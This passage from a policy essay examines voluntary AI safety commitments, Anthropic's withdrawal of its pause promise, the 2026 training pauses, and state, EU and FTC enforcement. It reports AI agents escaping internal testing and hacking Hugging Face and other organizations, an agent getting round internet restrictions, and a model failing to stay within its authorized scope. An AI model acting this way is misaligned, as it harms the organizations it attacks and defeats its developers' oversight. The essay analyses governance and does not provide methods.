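| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies averaged 53 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce any evidence.

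A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its weights well may have good reason not to describe how. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

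High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no such models and met most of the indicators automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway, so this part of the pledge was shallow in Downs's sense.

The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The association publishes technical guidance, which may have helped its members score higher. But all six were also among the first seven signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better.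 The same doubt arose about the volunteers in *Voting with Feet*.

Vague wording made some commitments easy to meet. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman looked at the companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the pledge. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such schemes but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought even a scheme with these gaps arguably complied. Responsible Care's pollution code gave chemical firms the same leeway.

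Failures were easier to spot where the commitments were specific. For example, the commitments mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself, which Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do. Meta responded that it tested its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

### A promise to stop

The Seoul signatories made a promise that could cost them much more. According to the UK government, each company would publish a framework setting its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined by February 2025.

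However, the law firm Freshfields points out that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. A company can raise a threshold it finds inconvenient and still keep the promise as written.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

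There is some evidence that this policy changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers) to meet its own standard. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, as it had hoped.

This is the company's account of its own success, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. But the account is plausible, because a safety team can point to a written requirement when colleagues want to launch, and can't point to a general wish to be careful. Anthropic adds that the burden of the safeguards was reasonable, so the episode shows a promise working when keeping it was manageable.

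### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version without the promise to pause. Anthropic left the commitment by rewriting the policy, though it announced and explained the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company gave three reasons for the change:

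- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they were dangerous, and slower studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

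Anthropic says that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for not doing this, because when a company makes a promise meaningless without saying so, outsiders still believe that they are protected.

It mainly argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Suppose three companies are building similar models. Each year the careful one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the others has a 4 per cent chance, for a total of about 9 per cent. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to about 8 per cent. But its rivals may win its customers and hurry ahead, and it may lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. If each rival's risk then rises by more than half a percentage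 point, the total risk is higher than it was before the pause.

The numbers are invented, but they show where the argument can be challenged. The old promise would have taken effect only if Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its models, and Anthropic might then no longer have been the careful company. If Anthropic's risk had also been 4 per cent, the total would have been about 12 per cent, and a pause would have reduced it to 8. Each rival's risk would have had to rise by more than 2 points to cancel the benefit.

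Anthropic could reply that its old standards were so strict that it might fail them and still be much safer than anyone else. That may be true of protection against the best-equipped states, which no company can currently provide. But it is a less persuasive reason for entirely dropping the promise to pause, since the company could have kept that promise for the requirements it was able to meet.

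Another criticism is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and if every developer reasons this way, none will stop. PC Gamer reported the change under the title *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

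The company also has a financial interest in concluding that it should carry on. The conclusion may still be right, but that interest is a reason for someone else to check the estimate of what rivals would do.

The membership model predicts this kind of departure, since a company bound only by its own policy has no member-only benefit to lose. Anthropic rewrote its promise when, by its own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead.

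Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and it remained a signatory after rewriting its policy. It is debatable whether the new policy still honours the promise made in Seoul. Anthropic was always free to define the thresholds itself, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it has kept that promise.

### What replaced the pause

Under the new version, Anthropic must disclose more about its safety work. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments", and publicly grade itself on whether it meets them. Every three to six months it must also publish a report on the risks of its models, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

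In some circumstances an outside expert must review the risk report and be given almost all of its text. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who should have no major conflict of interest. The company said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, although it was already running trials.

Outsiders may therefore learn more about a company that has promised less. A critical report could embarrass Anthropic into improving its safeguards or lead the company to revise the goal. In the policy, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot reach them, but it would have to enforce that promise itself.

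Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, each with a marked-up copy showing what had changed. A promise that its author revises every month gives competitors and the public little to rely on for the following year, even though many changes to a young policy will be sensible corrections.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept one part of the stronger standard but made it conditional. An appendix on competitors contains commitments meant to keep Anthropic in line with its own industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its position is close to that of Levi's taxpayer, who will pay if others do.

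The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment had to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards had to remain more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

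The two conditions would produce different results even between companies with the same motives. Suppose two developers each prefer strict safeguards if the other has them too. If both follow OpenAI's rule, they start with strict safeguards and keep them until one defects. If both apply Anthropic's condition to the most demanding safeguards, each waits for evidence that the other has adopted them, and they may wait forever. Independent inspection would be especially valuable in the second case, because it could give each developer confidence that it can't get from the other's announcements.

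OpenAI's rule has a different weakness, since one reckless company can give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards. Under such a rule, if five developers have strict safeguards and a sixth releases a dangerous model without any, all five may relax theirs. They must still be more protective than the sixth, but that requires very little when the sixth has no safeguards. Much depends on how seriously OpenAI takes its other test, that the adjustment should not add meaningfully to the overall risk.

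### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they were free to continue. These decisions are the best evidence that the companies will sometimes put safety before speed.

They followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models escaped from internal testing at both companies in July and hacked other organizations. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools.

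OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, and Anthropic described its own on 31 August. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's second pause in late September. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | What came before it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Its agents attack Hugging Face; it warns that a new model may have reached its highest level of cyber risk | The attack, with some help from its framework |
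| Anthropic pauses its riskier training and outside cyber evaluations for several weeks | It finds that its models have broken into three organizations | The break-ins |
| OpenAI promises to match Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the pledge in an essay | A rival's example |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training gets round restrictions on its internet access | The new incident |
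| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model does not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | The test results, after a summer of incidents |

OpenAI's first pause is the strongest evidence that a written promise can influence what a company does. Its framework calls for safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model's abilities reach the "critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, which is roughly what the framework required.

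But OpenAI made this decision less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and it seems to have acted differently before. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests were then done without appropriate security checks. The framework existed throughout, so the attack probably explains most of the change.

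Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a promise. In February the company withdrew its general promise to pause, but in August it stopped some of its training after learning of its own break-ins. Evidently, it did not need the promise to make a short pause. The episode also weakens the case for withdrawing the promise, since both companies paused without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic could fairly answer that suspending some training for several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until it has solved a difficult safety problem.

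OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like the conduct that the safety frameworks promise. The company tested the model, disliked the result and gave up a planned release, which probably cost it revenue. But it also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. It already faced a class-action lawsuit over Hugging Face, and another runaway agent could have led to more lawsuits. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have been as cautious about a danger that fell entirely on other people.

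Self-interest probably explains Responsible Care's success with accidents, and it applies here too. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer soon faces lawsuits, investigators and bad headlines. Stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon could do far more harm to people unconnected with the developer. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether developers will keep promises to guard against those dangers.

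The effect of staff pressure is difficult to trace. The warnings at OpenAI apparently achieved little before the attack. An open letter that summer, which relied on moral suasion alone, called for controlling the pace of AI development. The pauses that followed were narrower than the letter proposed and matched the incidents more closely. Employees may have had more influence after the attack, when an executive who ignored a warning could no longer say that the danger was hypothetical.

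Fear of regulation probably played a part, but it explains the timing less well than the break-ins do. President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so states, courts and investigators posed a more immediate threat. The two causes are hard to separate because the break-ins also made new rules more likely. A company that paused to prevent another break-in was also protecting itself from legislation.

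The evaluator pledge is the only decision in the table that another company's appeal seems to have prompted. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded outside evaluators, industry cooperation on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

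This is how an expectation effect should work. Each company has less to fear from scrutiny if its main rival accepts the same, and a public pledge makes the rival's acceptance more believable. An evaluator who works inside a company could also see more than an auditor who reads its paperwork. However, a company gives up little by promising to admit evaluators until they object to something profitable. The example also did not persuade everyone. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

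### Four layers and two deadlines

Amodei and Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord at the end of that month, along with the leaders of Google, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

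The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
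3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, as Mondaq points out. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the committee must do about a serious problem. Companies do not have to publish the audit results. The agreement relies on moral suasion. Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

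In the later years of Responsible Care, auditors checked management systems instead of emissions. AI auditors will similarly check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. The Accord does at least state one result the controls should achieve, which is that models do not break into other systems. If a model did, an auditor could report a clear failure.

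The Accord has some advantages over the 2023 commitments. Six companies are few enough to watch one another, and they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so disapproval may have some effect, as it did in Masclet's stable groups. But the arrangement carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow development.

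The text also says that the companies are committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces. A sentence later in importance but more useful to outsiders would have said when. The companies supplied dates on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. Reuters reported the schedule from a White House statement:

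| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair up to a point. A company without an auditor on 31 December would clearly be in breach, whereas nobody could have said on what day a company broke the 2023 promise to empower its safety teams.

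Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to verify compliance. The deadlines make the Accord more precise, and it is aimed mainly at companies that develop or deploy the most advanced models. It falls short on public verification. A company could meet every deadline while hiring an undemanding auditor and keeping a critical report private. A company that missed a deadline would have to explain itself at the next meeting, but could then carry on as before.

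## Attaching penalties to AI safety commitments

A company that misses a deadline under the White House Accord pays no fine. But since January 2026, California can fine a company that breaks its own published safety framework, because state law now requires it to follow the framework. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed related laws, and American consumer-protection agencies can act against companies that mislead customers about safety.

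| Law | What can bring a penalty | Who checks | Maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, misleading statements, missing documents or incident reports | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
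| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus failing to obtain an audit | Outside auditor and Attorney General | As in New York | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's duties for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | In force; investigation open |

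By early December 2026 no authority appears to have fined a developer for breaking a safety framework.

### California enforces what companies write

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

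The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. But the law lets the company decide where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the safeguards.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes companies for breaking a commitment but lets them remove it by rewriting the framework. Anthropic removed its promise to pause and published its reasons, which looks like the kind of change the law permits. A large developer still can't abandon its framework altogether, and it may not make misleading statements about whether it complies.

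For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Companies could treat such a small fixed sum as the price of a violation, as parents did with the fine at the Haifa day-care centres. However, the fine applies to each violation, and a lawsuit could reveal internal documents that embarrass the company far more than the payment does.

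The first public dispute came within weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive called the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. The framework required safeguards to prevent models at that level from deceiving their developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

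OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one couldn't. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such independence, only proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

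Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. California protects employees who give such tips, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue an employer that retaliates.

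According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers a mistake. The statute's definitions may explain why it did not apply. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It has to report a model that deceives it to get round controls only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

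### Audits and repeat offences

New York's RAISE Act follows California's design but sets a higher maximum fine for repeat offences. The legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for repeat offences, but negotiations with the governor cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois copied the lower amounts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It is the only one of the three states to require audits.

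From 2028 a large AI developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the processes work. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, lists a penalty for failing to obtain an audit. A developer that refuses an audit is therefore in breach of the law and still bound by it, whereas chemical distributors that refused inspection lost their membership and no longer had to follow the code.

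The auditor checks compliance with the Illinois Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass, which was also a weakness of Responsible Care's audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois lets developers rewrite their frameworks on the same terms as California does.

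Audits raise the chance of detecting a violation but not the size of the fine. If the chance of detecting a repeat violation rises from 10 to 75 per cent, the expected fine rises from $300,000 to $2.25 million. The smallest developer covered by California's law takes in almost $10 million a week, so it might still prefer the fine to delaying a profitable release by a few days.

Developers cannot withdraw from a state law, but they can lobby for a federal law to replace it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A weak federal law that replaced the state laws would release every developer from the state requirements at once.

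### A voluntary code inside a compulsory law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, regardless of what those companies have promised. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

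A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this some other way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

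A developer therefore gains little by leaving the code, because the law behind it still applies. To escape both, the developer would have to give up its European customers. In the membership model, this is a large increase in the cost of leaving.

The fines are also much larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several hundred times the Californian maximum for one violation. However, the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will impose fines.

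### Promises that mislead customers

In the United States, an ordinary promise can become enforceable without any law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, broadly, statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised outside safety tests on every model and then skipped them would be an obvious target for FTC action.

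The US Federal Trade Commission typically first obtains an order that forbids further deception, and a company that breaks the order can then face heavy fines. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the resulting order.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, at the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. That month it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according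 to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

State attorneys general have similar powers and have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its Attorney General called the suit the first of its kind by a state (Fortune, 2026). In August a coalition of states wrote to the company about Hugging Face. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was really isolated. The coalition thought this might have broken consumer-protection law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

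Eight states then sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

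These cases mostly concern what a chatbot does to the person using it. It would be harder to show that someone who bought a subscription for homework help relied on the developer's policy on biological weapons. Deception law also does little to stop companies from leaving, since a company that openly withdraws a promise no longer misleads anyone about its future conduct. A company can also avoid most of the risk by promising nothing in public.

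### Who should be punished: risk-takers or promise-breakers?

The state laws punish developers that break their own frameworks, while the European Union punishes developers that fail to control risk, whether or not they promised anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares a pure version of each approach in a mathematical model.

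Two developers race for a prize. In each round, a safe developer pays 1 point for precautions and advances 1 step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps. They share 4 points of market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete 100 steps wins 10,000 points, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe winner may lose all its gains in a disaster.

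With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, the model gives these average earnings per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet both earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe. This is the same structure as the two-player contribution game, with larger payoffs.

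The result depends on the chance of disaster. If it is only 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, more than two safe ones would, because they reach the prize sooner. Han and colleagues treat such risk-taking as useful innovation. If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, the dilemma arises only when the chance of disaster is roughly between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33 and 78 per cent here. Above that range, developers in the model learn to be safe without any pressure.

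Before the race, each developer can pledge to be safe, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that declines may take risks without punishment. This allows five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival pledges, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Quiet cooperator | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
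| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the cheat down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. The punisher also loses speed. A punisher who loses 0.3 still moves at 0.7 and overtakes the cheat, but one who loses 1 stops. Quiet cooperators leave the punishing to others, so they are second-order free riders. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing, and the model assigns no burden to anyone for carrying it out.

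Han and colleagues then calculated which strategies would spread among 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns most. At a 50 per cent risk, promises fail without punishment because a developer that cheats earns 76.2 points against a trusting rival. Punishment removes that advantage. When a developer declines to pledge, both it and its rival are unsafe, and it earns 38.5 points. By pledging, it could have earned 51 points minus the small cost of the pledge.

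At a 20 per cent risk, declining the pledge earns 61.6, so developers decline. Their choices therefore distinguish the two situations without a regulator having to measure the risk. A blanket penalty on unsafe work also suppresses the risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, penalties without pledges also leave more unsafe work in the dilemma range. When disaster is very likely, developers end up working safely under both systems.

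### What the model leaves out

In this model, being free to decline the pledge does little harm only because careful developers stop being careful when a rival won't pledge. If they stayed safe, a developer that declined would earn 76.2 points at a 50 per cent risk, and no selfish developer would pledge. The willing players in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues made a similar threat when they refused to proceed without full membership. But those players just kept their points, whereas here carrying out the threat makes a second developer reckless. With six developers instead of two, the five careful ones would have to decide whether a single refusal justified all of them racing.

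In the model, the pledge also binds developers until the race ends, but real developers can withdraw when the standard becomes burdensome. A penalty for cheating would then fall only on those that cheated without withdrawing first.

The most questionable assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe developers together earn 21.2 points a round more than two safe ones, or about 1,400 over the 67 rounds their race lasts. If a disaster also cost outsiders about 7,100 points, which is less than the prize, the expected harm to them would cancel this gain. For the catastrophes that SB 53 describes, the harm to outsiders could be many times the prize, so the case for letting developers decline is much weaker than it is for ordinary product risks.

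Han and colleagues assume that everyone sees a breach, so their model has no inspectors. A newer paper, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), models private regulators that check AI companies on a government's behalf. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, thorough inspection leads companies to behave safely, and the regulators then earn nothing by being thorough and become lax. In the model, it works better to pay regulators regularly and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found. Illinois might consider this arrangement for its auditors, whom the companies hire.

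### The advantage of being vague

A fine large enough to stop a company from breaking the promises in its safety framework may also discourage it from making precise ones. Suppose a company sees a one-in-five chance that it will later want to break a precise promise, and an even chance of being fined if it does. With a fine of $1 million, making the promise precise costs the company $100,000 on average, and the added trust of customers and staff could easily be worth more than that. With a fine of $100 million, the average cost is $10 million, and the company's lawyers will probably ask to weaken the promise with a word like "generally".

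California's SB 53 requires companies to address ten topics, so a company can't stay silent about, say, the security of its weights. This helps outsiders notice what is missing. But the company need only describe its approach, even in the loosest terms. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The European duty to reduce systemic risk goes further because it doesn't depend on the company's wording.

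The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that legislation could also address unclear wording. OpenAI said it had used the safety report published with the model to try to clarify its framework's wording. A legislature could require companies to clarify such wording before releasing a model, or have unclear wording interpreted against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Neither rule would strengthen a weak commitment, but a company would gain less from leaving its meaning unclear.

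### When rivals punish one another

Companies could instead enforce a standard among themselves by fining or expelling members that break it. American antitrust law limits such penalties, as the makers of Responsible Care found. The law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks similar to a cartel's agreement to limit output.

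Concern for safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978 and rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

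Antitrust law leaves more room for expulsion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, though it might have if the cooperative had controlled something its rivals needed to compete. This is awkward for a safety group because members' dependence on the group, which makes expulsion effective in Hechter's theory, also makes it legally risky.

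Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies may win, but successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against even a lawful agreement.

Supporters of an antitrust waiver can argue that developers willing to slow down if their rivals do the same must be able to agree to it. The Defense Production Act sets a precedent by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and giving participants a defence against antitrust claims. But established companies could use a safety agreement to keep out cheaper rivals. A waiver limited to common tests and incident reports would reduce this danger, though it wouldn't cover agreements on when to release or pause, where companies most need assurance from one another.

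Public penalties avoid much of the difficulty because a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework without any agreement among the company's competitors. Competitors can also report what they know to the regulator, as the nuclear operators' institute did.

### Penalties that arrive too early

Rules with fines attached are hard to change, and nobody yet knows which safety measures work best. Singer and colleagues (2026) warn in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

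Testing a commitment voluntarily can show what a sensible rule would contain. Anthropic learned from its policy that quick tests of biological knowledge could not establish whether a model was dangerous. If a 2023 law had made those tests the legal standard, companies might still be required to add safeguards, or excused from adding them, because of poor measurements. Geneticists likewise received binding guidelines only after they had paused and discussed the risks. California also waited before legislating, and SB 53's findings describe published frameworks as an established practice among the major developers.

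The Californian approach fixes fairly little in place. Companies must review their frameworks every year and can improve them at any time. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will also recommend changes to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. But rules can become outdated by being too narrow as well as too strict, and the department does not have to review the definition of a reportable incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack.

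Delaying penalties also has drawbacks, some of which affect people outside the industry. If companies expect their voluntary experiments to become law, they will be careful about what they write down, so there may be less to learn from the experiments. One option is to introduce penalties in stages. Fines for lying about a safety test can start immediately, because they don't require knowing which test is best. Fines for failing to reach a particular level of safety need better measurements.

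### What a safety group could withhold

The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious group to enforce a standard among developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its founding rules opened membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. The rules set no minimum level of safety and no penalty for a member that lowers its standards.

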